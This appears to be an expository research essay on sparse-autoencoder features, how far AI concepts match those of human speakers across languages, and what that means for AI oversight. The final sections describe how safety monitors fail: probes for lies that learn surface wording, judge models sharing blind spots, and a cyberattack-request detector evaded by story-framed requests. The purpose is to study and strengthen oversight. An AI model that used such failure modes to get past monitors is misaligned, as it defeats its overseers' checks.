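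The researchers used Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of similar size, and in others they used the weights from before training. As a further control, they gave a trained model random noise in place of each token's usual vector, so the same word had a different vector each time. They trained dictionaries on every version and scored labels for 100 features from each dictionary.

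In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. Training gave a clearer advantage in small models. A random network can do well on this test because it receives the same vector each time a given word appears and carries much of that information from layer to layer. The autoencoder can then find a feature for the word "Tuesday", and a labeller will describe it correctly, but the label describes the text rather than anything the model has learned.

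The random and trained models did differ in the range of tokens each feature responded to. Features in random models tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every layer, while features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range, as we would expect if they represented more abstract properties.

Two untrained models could both have a feature for "Tuesday". Given the same text, those features would be active on the same tokens and would match. This is a problem for claims of universality, and the keyword filter that Lan and colleagues use might even favour such matches.

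Lan and colleagues compared a trained Pythia-70M with a version that kept its trained word vectors but had random weights elsewhere. Similarity was very low, and only about 1% of feature pairs passed the filters. This suggests that their scores depend on training, though their other comparisons with dictionaries of this quality also kept few pairs, about 2% to 4%. A more demanding control would compare two untrained models, which are the most likely to share features for single words.

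### Partly random dictionaries

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) left the language model unchanged and made the dictionary partly random. In one version, they fixed the decoder directions at their random starting values. In another, they let each direction change but kept its cosine similarity to its starting value at 0.8 or more. In a third, they fixed the encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and trained only its activation threshold and the decoder.

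These dictionaries did nearly as well as fully trained ones on the usual tests:

| Test | Partly random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of automatic labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detection of known concepts with a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted changes to the model's output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

It would be wrong to conclude that trained features are no better than random ones, because the partly random dictionaries still learned a great deal. A cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. If r is the starting direction and u is any direction at right angles to it, the limit allows

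d = 0.8r + 0.6u

which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with u. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions usually have a similarity close to 0, so 0.6 is a substantial move towards u. With the decoder restricted, the encoder could also still learn when to activate each feature. The results do show that good scores are weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own features.

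Korznikov and colleagues noticed that in ordinary training, decoder directions often stay close to their starting values while the reconstruction improves quickly. This may help explain why seeds matter. Two dictionaries trained with different seeds would end up with different directions, and two trained with the same seed could make the models look more alike than they are.

The true features of real models are unknown, so the researchers also created artificial data from 3,200 known features. Each data point was a vector of 100 numbers that combined about 20 of the features. They gave the autoencoders the correct number of features and the correct average number active at once. When all features were equally common, one design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them, and the three other designs recovered almost none. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK recovered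 43% and the others only 7% to 9%. Yet all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, so reconstruction quality did not reveal that most of the features were missing.

Nearly all the features found in the artificial data were among the most common. If the same happens with language models, matched features will mostly represent common words and topics, so their universality will be poor evidence about rarer concepts. The artificial data was built on the assumption that representations are sums of separate directions. This may not be true of real models, but the designs that failed did so even on data that suited them.

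### Different features in the same subspace

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) studied seed dependence in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a different seed. For each feature in one dictionary, they counted how many of the others contained a match, meaning a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between decoder directions. On average, features reappeared in about 75% of the dictionaries. Most were either very stable or very unstable, with few in between.

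The 75% is much higher than the 30% and 42% that Paulo and Belrose found, but the studies used different models, and the earlier one had larger dictionaries and required encoder vectors to match as well. No single rate of seed dependence applies to every autoencoder.

Unstable features were active less often and usually depended on details of spelling or punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatic explanations, compared with 11.3% for stable features. Stable features more often responded to phrases, grammatical roles and broader meanings. Removing a set of stable features harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen to offset how much less often unstable features are active.

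Together, the unstable features in one dictionary covered much the same region, or *subspace*, as the unstable features in another, so they were not simply noise. Any two directions that aren't parallel are enough to describe every position on a flat sheet of paper, so two people can describe the same sheet using different pairs of directions. Similarly, autoencoders with different seeds may cover the same subspace with different features. This resembles the view that minds share a space of meanings but divide it differently, except that here the model is the same and the different divisions come from the autoencoders used to measure it.

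The agreement is less surprising if the subspace is large. The unstable features had an effective dimension of about 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. Even two unrelated subspaces of that size would overlap a lot, because a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions contains, on average, 60% of the squared length of any vector. The baseline for the observed overlap is therefore about 60%, not zero.

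Gerasimov and colleagues also built more reliable dictionaries. They pooled features from several seeds, removed near-duplicates, and started a new dictionary from the features most likely to reappear. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructed the representations almost as well as an ordinary one, and a larger share of its features were stable. A search for universal features could start from such a dictionary for each model, but these dictionaries would leave out some unstable features that help with reconstruction.

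### When one direction dominates

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, traced some of the instability among the features that seem most important to *massive activations*. These are extremely large values that language models often produce at certain tokens, in a few entries of their vectors. They help direct the model's attention and can be largely independent of what the text means. In the middle layers of the ten models studied, a single direction accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance, mainly because of these values.

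Delisle and Tan measured a feature's importance by how much the model's predictions worsened when they set that feature to zero. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a dictionary trained with a different seed, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. Across the whole dictionary, however, important features tended weakly to be more stable, which is consistent with the finding that stable features matter more. The pattern reverses only at the top of the ranking, so a comparison of large random samples could easily miss the reversal.

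The reason is that many combinations of features can rebuild one dominant direction. Suppose that direction is (1, 0) and the dictionary contains two features pointing at an angle θ on either side of it:

(cos θ, sin θ) and (cos θ, −sin θ)

If each feature has a strength of 1/(2 cos θ), the two add up to exactly (1, 0), because their sideways parts cancel. This works for any angle below 90 degrees, so each seed can learn a different pair. TopK autoencoders limit the number of active features but not their strength, so they don't favor one angle over another. Setting one feature to zero leaves the other's sideways part uncancelled, which can disrupt the model's predictions and make both features look important.

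A penalty on total strength would favour a small angle θ between each feature and the dominant direction, since the total is 1/cos θ. The total is 1 when both features point along that direction and 2 when they are 60 degrees away from it. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty for GPT-2, the share of the top 50 features that recurred with another seed rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction.

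In the affected models, removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the autoencoder's output afterwards raised the share of top features that recurred from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For joint dictionaries trained on pairs of activation sets from one model, the same correction raised the share from 3–4% to 83–93%. Without this correction, a researcher who looked for one model's most important features in another could easily conclude that the models had almost nothing in common.

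Across whole dictionaries, however, only 44% to 68% of features recurred even after the correction. Massive activations explain why the most prominent features were unstable, but they leave much of the general instability unexplained. Massive activations can also make reconstruction look better than it is. Most of what distinguishes one passage from another lies outside the dominant direction, and one dictionary for Qwen-2.5-7B missed 33% of the variance there even though it explained 99.96% of the total variance.

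### Controls for a claim of universality

A match that comes from the models should survive reasonable changes in the method, and it should weaken when the models have learned nothing. This suggests five controls:

| What the researcher changes | What to expect if the models share the feature |
|---|---|
| The dictionaries' random seeds | The feature recurs in most dictionaries for each model, and the match recurs with it |
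| The models' weights, replaced with random numbers | The match disappears, even between two untrained models |
| The size and design of the dictionaries | The match persists, although one feature may split into several |
| The text for training and matching | The match persists on text of other kinds and in other languages |
| The passages for testing the label | The label predicts the feature's activity in both models on new passages |

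Lan and colleagues tried versions of the first four, though with different pairs of dictionaries, and they reported average scores without tracking whether particular features still matched after each change. Their results show why the text used to match features and the text used to train the dictionaries need separate tests. Scores stayed much the same when they changed the matching text and kept the dictionaries, but two layers had almost no similarity when they compared Pythia-70M dictionaries trained on different text. Those dictionaries also differed in how much text they were trained on and how many features could be active, so the choice of text may not be the only cause.

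Ognev and colleagues found that SharedSAE's results held on English Wikipedia, which they had not used in training. But the training text was also in English, so they have yet to test whether the results hold in other languages.

The design of the dictionary can matter as much as its seed. For GPT-2, Delisle and Tan found that only 5.5% of the top 50 features recurred across seeds with a TopK autoencoder, but all of them did with an older design that penalises total activation strength. A researcher who used only one design could therefore conclude that the model's features are stable or that they are not, depending on the design. Choosing the more stable design doesn't solve this problem, because a procedure can make the same mistake every time.

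Labels need a similar check, because a label's score depends partly on which models write and test it. Delisle and Tan had one AI model write labels for features and another use those labels to pick out new passages where the features were active. They scored the results on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the top features of an ordinary Pythia-1.4B dictionary, the average score was 0.551 when a Qwen model wrote the labels and a Mistral model tested them, and 0.669 when the two swapped roles.

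Their test compared active passages with random inactive ones, and the two are often easy to tell apart. A label such as "green" could pass because most random passages mention neither colour nor freshness. Passages like those about the cut bamboo and the old green door would be a harder test. If a label written for one model predicts another model's responses to such passages, the match is much less likely to come from the method.

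## How far model concepts match those of human speakers

A feature that passes all of these controls comes from the models rather than the method, but people may still have no concept like it. To find out, researchers have to compare the models with people directly. Some ask a model questions that people have also answered, such as what to call a colour. Others check whether things people consider alike have similar vectors inside the model. The two approaches can produce different results, as naming and pointing did for monolingual Tsimane' speakers.

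### Colour names

Colour naming allows the closest comparison with typology, because a model can do almost the same task as a fieldworker's speakers. In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) showed 330 colour chips to six models that take both pictures and text, and told them to name each chip with a single common English word. The models gave the human name for 83% to 100% of the 111 strongly coloured chips that people name consistently. Agreement was lower, at 64% to 83%, when the researchers compared the answers for all 330 chips with those of two computer models of human colour naming.

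We can't say whether the lower figures, such as 80%, are poor or typical without knowing how an ordinary English speaker would score on the same test. That speaker would also score below 100%, because the remaining chips include pale and in-between colours that people name differently, and the test counts a reasonable minority answer as a mistake.

In a second experiment, the models freely described each of 957 colours 100 times. All of them shared 21 terms, including "peach", "teal" and "lavender", which made up 67.7% of the answers. Two models rarely used other terms, while others often added words like "light" and "dark". The researchers also compared four sizes of InternVL that differed only in the part that handles language. The colour vocabulary changed with size, so some differences in naming arise after the model has processed the picture.

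Gomez-Villa and colleagues then asked the same question in nine other languages. They counted the colour terms that every model used in each language, and found 22 in Chinese, 21 in English and 13 in Spanish, but only six or seven in French, Italian and Portuguese. French has plenty of colour words, and the researchers attribute the difference to training data. But a single model with weak French can remove a term from the list, so the count reflects the worst model in each language more than the typical one.

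These counts also compare the models only with one another. Russian, for example, has separate basic words for light and dark blue. To learn whether a model has the Russian categories, a researcher would need to compare the word it uses for each color chip with the word Russian speakers use.

### The odd one out

Similarity judgements can reveal groupings that people have no single word for. Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, used 4.7 million human judgements about pictures of 1,854 objects. For each judgement, a person saw three objects and picked the one least like the others. They simulated the same task for VGG-16, an older network that classifies photographs, by treating the two pictures whose vectors had the largest inner product as the matching pair and the third as the odd one out.

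The researchers then looked for a small set of dimensions that would predict the choices, with each object scoring zero or more on each dimension. Predicting people's choices took 68 dimensions, and predicting the network's took 70. The similarities between objects implied by people's dimensions correlated moderately (0.55) with those implied by the network's.

The human dimensions were more often about meaning than the network's were. Two experts, who did not know which dimensions came from people, classified most of the human ones as being about meaning, such as whether something is food. They classified more of the network's dimensions as being about appearance, such as roundness or stringiness, or as a mix of the two. Four other networks had this bias toward appearance. It was weaker in CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions.

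Even dimensions that seemed to match could cover different things. People and the network both had a dimension for animals, but on the network's dimension some animals scored very low, while cages and wire mesh scored high. The usual checks on labels had not revealed such problems. The researchers had mapped which parts of a picture raised a dimension's score and had generated pictures to score as high as possible. Both tests supported the labels, but like the strongest passages for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, they covered the cases where the label worked best.

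People and the network also often chose the same odd one out using different dimensions. Their agreement on those pictures is therefore weak evidence that they would agree about new ones, such as a picture of an animal that doesn't look like other animals.

### Categories and their typical members

People regard some members of a category as better examples than others. For instance, they consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, digitised three classic studies from the 1970s in which people rated how well items fitted categories such as furniture, fruit and birds. They compared the combined data, which cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, with the internal vectors of more than 40 language models. They left out closed models like GPT-5, whose vectors they could not access.

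First they used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort each model's vectors into as many clusters as there were human categories. They measured agreement between the clusters and the categories by adjusted mutual information, which has the same scale as the adjusted Rand index and also corrects for chance. Agreement averaged about 0.45 for the models' initial vectors, before any processing of context, and about 0.55 for each model's best layer. Picking the best layer raises the second figure somewhat, but the first involves no such choice and is already far above chance.

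Such broad categories don't require a large model. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, as high as the scores of models 100 times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give each word a single fixed vector, did about as well as modern models. Counting which words occur in similar passages seems to be enough to recover much of the difference between fruit and furniture.

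Models matched people less closely on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how similar each item's vector was to the vector for its category name, such as "robin" to "bird", and correlated the results with people's ratings of how typical the items were. The rank correlation was 0.38 for BERT but below 0.15 for most of the text-generating models. It was lower still in the layers that separated the categories best.

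This shows that closeness to the category name is a poor guide to typicality in these models, but the models could represent typicality in some other way or report it correctly when asked. The researchers also draw a more ambitious conclusion, that models compress meaning more efficiently than people do, but the basis for it is weaker. In their scoring, a group does better when its members' vectors lie close to the group's average. K-means chooses clusters to make those distances small, while people formed categories such as furniture without using a model's vectors, so the clusters were almost certain to score better.

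### What text leaves out

A person's concept of a flower includes how it smells and how it feels to hold one. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, tested how much of this a model can learn from text. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini rate about 4,442 English words on 18 features, with instructions that closely followed those given to people. They then compared the answers with two published sets of human ratings, from 829 and 3,500 people. Seven of the features, such as how exciting a word is, were not tied to a particular sense or movement. Six were about senses, and five were about actions with parts of the body, such as the torso.

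Xu and colleagues did not expect a model to match anyone perfectly. They calculated how closely pairs of people agreed and used this as a baseline for how closely a model agreed with each person. The table gives the number of features on which they found no evidence that the model did worse than another person:

| Kind of feature | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not about senses or movement (7) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
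| Senses (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Movement (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 and Gemini, which had also learned from images, were closer to people on features related to vision. Both sets of human ratings were public before these models came out, so the models may have memorised some of them. But memorisation would have helped with smell as much as with excitement, so it can't easily explain why the models did better on one than the other.

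Doing as well as another person is a lower standard than it may seem, because individuals vary a lot. Suppose each person's ratings combine the true average of the population with independent personal variation, and that the ratings of any two people have a correlation of ρ. Each person then has a correlation of √ρ with the average. If a model's correlation with the average is c, and its errors are unrelated to anyone's personal variation, its correlation with one person is

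c√ρ

A model agrees with a person as well as two people agree with each other when c, its correlation with the population's average, equals √ρ, where ρ is the agreement between two people. When ρ is 0.36, a model needs a correlation of only 0.6 with that average to do as well as a typical person.

Averaging a group's ratings largely cancels out the differences between individuals. But if a model differs from people in the same way every time, averaging 50 runs won't remove the difference. So a model can match individual people as well as they match one another and still be a poor substitute for a group.

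These four models are old, but some newer ones share the weakness. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) starts from the same gap. In another 2026 study, two Gemma 3 models rated words much less accurately for sensory features than for other features.

### What models say and what their features track

*The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) mainly studied abstract words. It measured models' responses in two tasks and also examined the models' internal features. People asked about "art" might mention a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert, as well as other abstract ideas such as creativity.

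In the first task, 21 models each listed four properties or situations associated with each of 293 abstract nouns. Another model sorted the answers into four kinds: senses and movement, emotions and other internal states, social matters, and verbal associations. This gave each noun a profile showing the share of answers of each kind, such as half social and half verbal. For each kind, the researchers correlated the models' shares with people's across the nouns, then averaged the four correlations.

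The best model's correlation with people was only about 0.38, while two groups of people would have a correlation of about 0.97 with each other. GPT-5.4 scored 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.26. Models gave more verbal associations than people and mentioned emotions and internal states less often. Larger models were not reliably closer to people. The scores hardly changed when two of the researchers sorted some of the answers by hand.

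This baseline is stricter than the one Xu and colleagues used, because a group's average is much more stable than one person's answers. Chlapanis and colleagues ran each model ten times, but one person who answered ten times might also fall well short of 0.97. Individual quirks can't fully explain the gap, though, because the models were much closer to one another than to people, even across companies. The researchers suggest that overlapping training text and similar later training may be part of the reason. Models without the later training were moderately closer to people.

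The human answers came from a study of German words, but the models received English translations, so some of the gap could come from differences between the two languages. Those differences are unlikely to explain most of the gap, because a second experiment with different words, people and coding gave almost the same results, 0.37 for the best models and 0.92 for people.

In the second task, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 features, such as colour, emotion and morality, using a prompt of the form "I relate this word to" followed by the feature. The best model reached 0.76, close to the human figure of about 0.87, and larger models did better. The two tasks used different word lists, but the contrast remained for the 93 words they shared, on which models reached 78.4% of the human figure when rating and 31.8% when listing properties.

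Models therefore seem to have much of the relevant knowledge, but when they answer freely, they do not use it as people do. Fieldworkers see a milder version of this in people. For example, some Yélî Dnye speakers accepted a broader word that they had not used at first.

Chlapanis and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders to look for related features inside two Gemma 3 models. They started with 425 nouns that earlier studies had linked to the senses, internal states, social life or abstract content. For each noun, they wrote sentences that ended just before it and recorded which features were active when the model was about to produce it. They measured how strongly each of these candidate features responded when the model was about to list a word's properties, and compared these responses with people's ratings of the word.

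For most of the 14 rated dimensions, the best feature had a correlation of between 0.6 and 0.8 with the human ratings. Luck alone can't explain this, because the best of 10,000 unrelated features would typically reach only about 0.14 with 751 words. For some dimensions, the best feature matched the human ratings more closely than the model's own ratings did, but that comparison favours the feature, since the researchers picked it from many candidates and had only one set of ratings from the model.

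The researchers also fixed some features at a high value while the model listed properties. Raising the feature for social content increased social answers by 14.7%, and raising the one for internal states increased answers about internal states by 9.4%, so the features affect what the model writes. But raising them did not close the gap with people, and some features also responded to words outside their supposed topic. Both models come from one family, and the researchers call this part exploratory.

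A claim that a model "has" a human concept could refer to its features, its ratings or its unprompted answers. In this study, the features and ratings matched people much more closely than the unprompted answers did. The study measured features and answers with different tasks and different numbers of models, so the correlations can't be compared directly. Still, a matched feature is poor evidence that the model will use the concept when a person would.

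### Listeners in three languages

*Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* compared models with people who speak different languages. Its 49 English, 35 Chinese and 28 French speakers listened to *The Little Prince* in their own language while a scanner recorded their brain activity. The researchers gave each text to a version of the model BERT trained only on that language. For each listener, they used eight of the story's nine parts to fit a formula predicting brain activity from the model's vectors, then tested it on the ninth.

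A formula fitted to one English listener also predicted the activity of French and Chinese listeners as they heard the same sentences. It worked slightly less well across languages than within one, with clear differences in regions that process speech sounds. The map of where prediction succeeded within a language had a correlation of 0.974 with the map across languages.

That figure shows that prediction works in the same parts of the brain, not that speakers of the three languages have the same categories. A formula could predict well by tracking whether a sentence is about a journey, a drawing or a flower, which is the same in every translation. For this comparison, the researchers averaged brain activity over whole sentences, which hides differences between words, though they report similar results word by word. They also point out that the book is for children and that its translators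 tried to preserve the meaning.

A further test replaced the English text with machine translations into other languages, using a BERT model trained on about 100 languages. The closer a language's vectors were to the English ones, the better they predicted English listeners' brain activity, with a correlation of 0.869. But the formula had been trained on English vectors, so similar vectors were bound to give similar predictions. The result is therefore poor evidence that English speakers' concepts are closer to German speakers' than to Arabic speakers'.

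### A model that learned to translate

A model that covers many languages could show which concepts they share and where they differ. Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, studied a version of Meta's NLLB-200, which translates between 200 languages. The test used words for 101 basic concepts, such as water, night and skin, in 135 languages. Mathewson split the vector for concept c in language l into four parts:

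v(c, l) = average + concept(c) + language(l) + remainder(c, l)

When the model read each word on its own, the concept part accounted for 44.7% of the variation, the language part for 25.7%, and the remainder for 29.6%. The language part shifts all of a language's words in the same direction, so subtracting it brought translations of the same word much closer together.

The remainder is the most interesting part for a typologist because it contains any effect of a language grouping things differently from its neighbours. The concept part is the same for every language and the language part is the same for every concept, so the effect can't appear in either. The remainder also contains any noise and translation errors, but Mathewson found that it is partly systematic. In languages where the word for "man" departs from the common pattern, the word for "woman" tends to depart in a similar direction.

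Mathewson also compared the model with a database of *colexification*, the use of one word for two concepts. Concept pairs that share a word in at least three language families, such as bark and skin, had an average similarity of 0.37, compared with 0.29 for pairs that never do. The difference remained when Mathewson left out languages that use the same word for both. A model can therefore reflect a grouping found in some human languages even when its input is in a language that lacks that grouping.

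Training explains much of this. Training one shared encoder to translate between so many languages strongly favors giving translations similar vectors. And if some languages use one word for both bark and skin, the model has to use that word's vector to translate both, which should draw the two concepts together. The results show that a shared space is enough for translation, but they are weak evidence about models not trained to translate.

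The colour results may partly reflect how common the words are. Along the direction in which they varied most, the eleven basic colour terms fell in nearly the order in which Berlin and Kay thought languages acquire them, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for ten of the terms. But the terms thought to be acquired earlier also tend to be common, short words. Controlling for word length reduced the ordinary correlation for all eleven from 0.89 to 0.70, and length is only a rough stand-in for how common a word is. The test also needed a translation of each English colour term in all 135 languages, even those without a basic term for that colour. A language with one word for both green and blue would still need a separate entry for each.

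### Whose concepts set the standard

Most of the people in these studies spoke English, German, Chinese or French, which is a narrow sample for a claim about "human concepts". Berinmo, for example, has one word for most of green and blue. If a Berinmo speaker had taken Gomez-Villa and colleagues' colour test and the answers were translated into English, the speaker would have made many "mistakes" despite naming colours as well as other Berinmo speakers do. Speakers on Rossel Island would have scored even lower, because they left many of the colour chips undescribed in Levinson's study.

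Adding more languages doesn't solve the problem if researchers then average them. If half of all languages placed a boundary between hues 10 and 11 on a chart, and the other half between hues 14 and 15, the average boundary would fall at about 12.5, where no language has one. A model with its boundary there would match the average human perfectly but wouldn't match any actual speaker. The concept part of Mathewson's formula is an average of this kind.

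Models may also match the concepts of some communities better than others because they were trained on more of those communities' text. In the translation model, the average distance to words in other languages was 0.24 for words from 40 widely used languages and 0.30 for words from 95 languages with less training text. The 95 languages may really differ more from other languages, or the model may have learned them badly. Only speakers' own judgements could distinguish between these explanations.

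### Human differences as a yardstick

Since people who speak different languages also differ from one another, their differences can give a model's score a scale. Let d be any measure of how differently two groups name or sort the same stimuli. Call the model M, two separate groups of English speakers E₁ and E₂, and speakers of an unrelated language L. A model's relative distance from English speakers is then

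R = (d(M, E₁) − d(E₂, E₁)) / (d(L, E₁) − d(E₂, E₁))

If R is 0, the model differs from English speakers no more than two groups of English speakers differ from each other. If R is 1, it differs from them as much as speakers of the other language do. Suppose two English groups differ on 10% of the stimuli, speakers of the other language differ from them on 40%, and the model differs on 22%. Then R is (22 − 10)/(40 − 10), or 0.4, so the model is closer to English speakers than speakers of the other language are. In another domain, the same 22% could be far outside the human range.

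R is useful only for measures that differ between languages. When predictions of brain activity carry over almost unchanged from English to Chinese listeners, the denominator is close to zero and R means little. Such a measure can't show which language's categories a model has, even if the model scores well on it. Researchers need stimuli that languages are known to categorise differently, such as colours near the boundary between green and blue.

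Distance alone also does not distinguish unusual groupings from nonhuman ones. A model that grouped green with blue would disagree with English speakers but agree with most of the languages that Kay and Maffi mapped. If it instead grouped yellow with purple but not the hues between them, it would match no known language, even if it disagreed with English on the same number of chips. So for each pair of stimuli, a researcher should also record what share of languages use one word for both, and look for pairs where the model disagrees with all or nearly all of them.

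Artificial learners can communicate well using categories that differ from human ones. Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, trained small networks, far simpler than a language model, on English speakers' colour names. The networks then played a game in which one named a colour and another had to pick it out. They usually succeeded, but some of their categories had gaps, which human colour categories usually don't. Their "green", for example, could include two shades but not the ones between them. Giving each speaker many listeners instead of one made the categories more human-like, probably because conventions private to one pair no longer worked.

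The limits of the human range depend on which languages are sampled. If the sample included only European languages, the range would be too narrow and some human groupings would be counted as errors. With a very varied sample, almost any grouping might resemble one found in some language, so R should be calculated for each language separately as well. Lindsey and Brown also found that speakers of the same language often use different colour-naming patterns, which a comparison of group averages would hide.

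Typologists have already collected much of the human data, in the World Color Survey and in work such as Carstensen and colleagues' study of the spatial pictures. Researchers could show those pictures to a vision-language model and ask where the yellow object is, first in English and then in the study's other languages. They would also need new pictures, in case the model had learned the published answers.

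Prompting a model in several languages would test whether its categories change with the language. Japanese has a broad word that describes the position of both a lamp over a table and a pencil on a desk. If a model answering in Japanese consistently distinguished these scenes, as English does with "over" and "on", it would be applying English categories to Japanese words.

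## What agreement must show before overseers can rely on it

How closely a model's concepts need to match human ones depends on what overseers use them for. A model that calls teal green when most people call it blue is unlikely to do much harm. But if a model's concept of a lie leaves out some lies, overseers who use that concept to catch the model lying will miss those lies.

### What a mismatch does

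An overseer who monitors a feature labelled "harmful requests" assumes that it responds to harmful requests in general, including ones unlike the passages that suggested the label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this kind of assumption by having a language model write passages similar to those that activated a feature, then checking whether the feature responded to the new ones too. Of 1,347 Gemma-2-2B features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 responded to at most half of the new passages, and 23 to at most a fifth. Poor imitation doesn't explain these failures, because in a blind test people rated 79% of the new passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. Most features did well, but the researchers had excluded about four fifths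 of their sample, including rare features, which may be the ones that matter for unusual kinds of harm.

Overseers can also train a detector, often called a probe, on a model's representations. They collect labelled examples, such as lies and honest answers, and fit a vector w and a constant b so that the score

w · x + b

is high when x is the representation of a lie. Such a detector is cheap to run because the model computes x anyway. But any property that separates the training examples will produce a good fit, so the detector may learn the wording or topic of those particular lies. It would then miss lies in other words and flag honest people's phrases as lies.

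Written instructions depend on the model understanding words as the writer does. In an informal experiment, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, taught the model Gemma-3-4B a new word that made it answer in a single sentence, then asked it for synonyms. One of them was "lack". When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's replies shrank from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median reply of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never seen the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. Both models come from Google, so this meaning of "lack" may have a common origin, but English speakers don't know it. A developer who tells a model to avoid "harm" therefore has no guarantee that the model applies the word to the same things people do.

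Developers also use models to grade and correct other models, because people can't read everything that models write. The grader's concept of a good answer then replaces a human one. If the grader shares a misconception with the model it is grading, it will approve the resulting mistakes.

### Judges that think like the models they judge

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far two models agree on multiple-choice questions beyond what their accuracy would produce. The observed agreement A is the average, over N questions, of the chance that the two models would pick the same option:

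A = (1/N) Σ(questions) Σ(options) p₁(o) p₂(o)

If the models give the correct option average probabilities a₁ and a₂, and each question has m options, the agreement to expect from unrelated models is

E = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) / (m − 1)

The chance-adjusted score, which they call CAPA, is then

κ = (A − E) / (1 − E)

Suppose two models always choose one of four options and are each right 80% of the time. If their answers were unrelated, they would agree on about 65% of the questions. If they agree on 80%, κ is about 0.42. The 65% baseline treats all questions as equally hard, so κ would also be above zero if the two models were simply less accurate on the same questions.

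Nine models then judged free-text answers from 39 models, without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this is legitimate, since more accurate models deserve higher marks and also resemble the judges more. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, 51% to 41%. Grading can therefore be unfair even when no model grades its own work.

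Differences between models are also useful in training. In *weak-to-strong generalisation*, a large model learns from a smaller one's answers and ends up better than its teacher. Researchers study it partly because people may have to supervise models more capable than themselves. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the large models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, although their teachers scored 79.2%. The large models gained more on tasks where they and their teachers had made different mistakes (a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy).

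One explanation is that training brings out what the large model already knew. Goel and colleagues tested this by training another copy of each large model on the correct answers. On questions that this copy got wrong and the small teacher got right, the large model trained by the teacher still answered 42.2% correctly. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, but the result suggests that teachers also pass on *complementary knowledge*, which the student lacks.

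Agreement among models can therefore weaken oversight. Suppose a model and its judge would each get 10% of questions wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will make the same mistake on at most 1% of questions. If their mistakes are identical, the judge will catch none of them. Goel and colleagues also found, in a sample of 130 models, that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even across developers, which fits the correlated errors found on other leaderboards. These findings are correlations, and nobody has yet made a model less like its judge without also making it less capable. Still, if models do converge on the same features, they may well share blind spots too.

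### Errors at the boundary

A high average score can conceal errors in the cases that matter most. Suppose a detector matches human judgement on all clear cases and on 60% of boundary cases. If a share b of all cases lie at the boundary, its accuracy is

(1 − b) + 0.6b = 1 − 0.4b

When 5% of cases are boundary cases, the detector is 98% accurate. If optimisation raises that share to half, accuracy falls to 80%, although the detector hasn't changed. The optimisation could be a user rewording a request until it gets through, or training that rewards a model for answers that the detector passes. Accuracy may fall even further, because someone who tries many wordings will keep the ones that work, so the boundary cases would come mostly from the 40% of boundary cases that the detector gets wrong. If all of them did, accuracy would be 50%.

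Detectors that Google DeepMind built to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks had a similar problem. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, report that their chosen detector missed 8.6% of ordinary short requests for such help. They then had a language model disguise such requests as part of a story, while another model checked that the replies were still harmful. The detector missed 42.5% of these. It also wrongly flagged 6.7% of innocent questions about security, such as how a famous break-in worked, compared with 0.7% of ordinary harmless requests.

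One remedy is to let the detector decide only when its score is very high or very low, and pass other cases to a larger model. Kramár and colleagues found that passing on about 8% of cases gave fewer errors than using either system alone, though the margin of error was wide. This works only if boundary cases get middling scores and the larger model judges them as people would.

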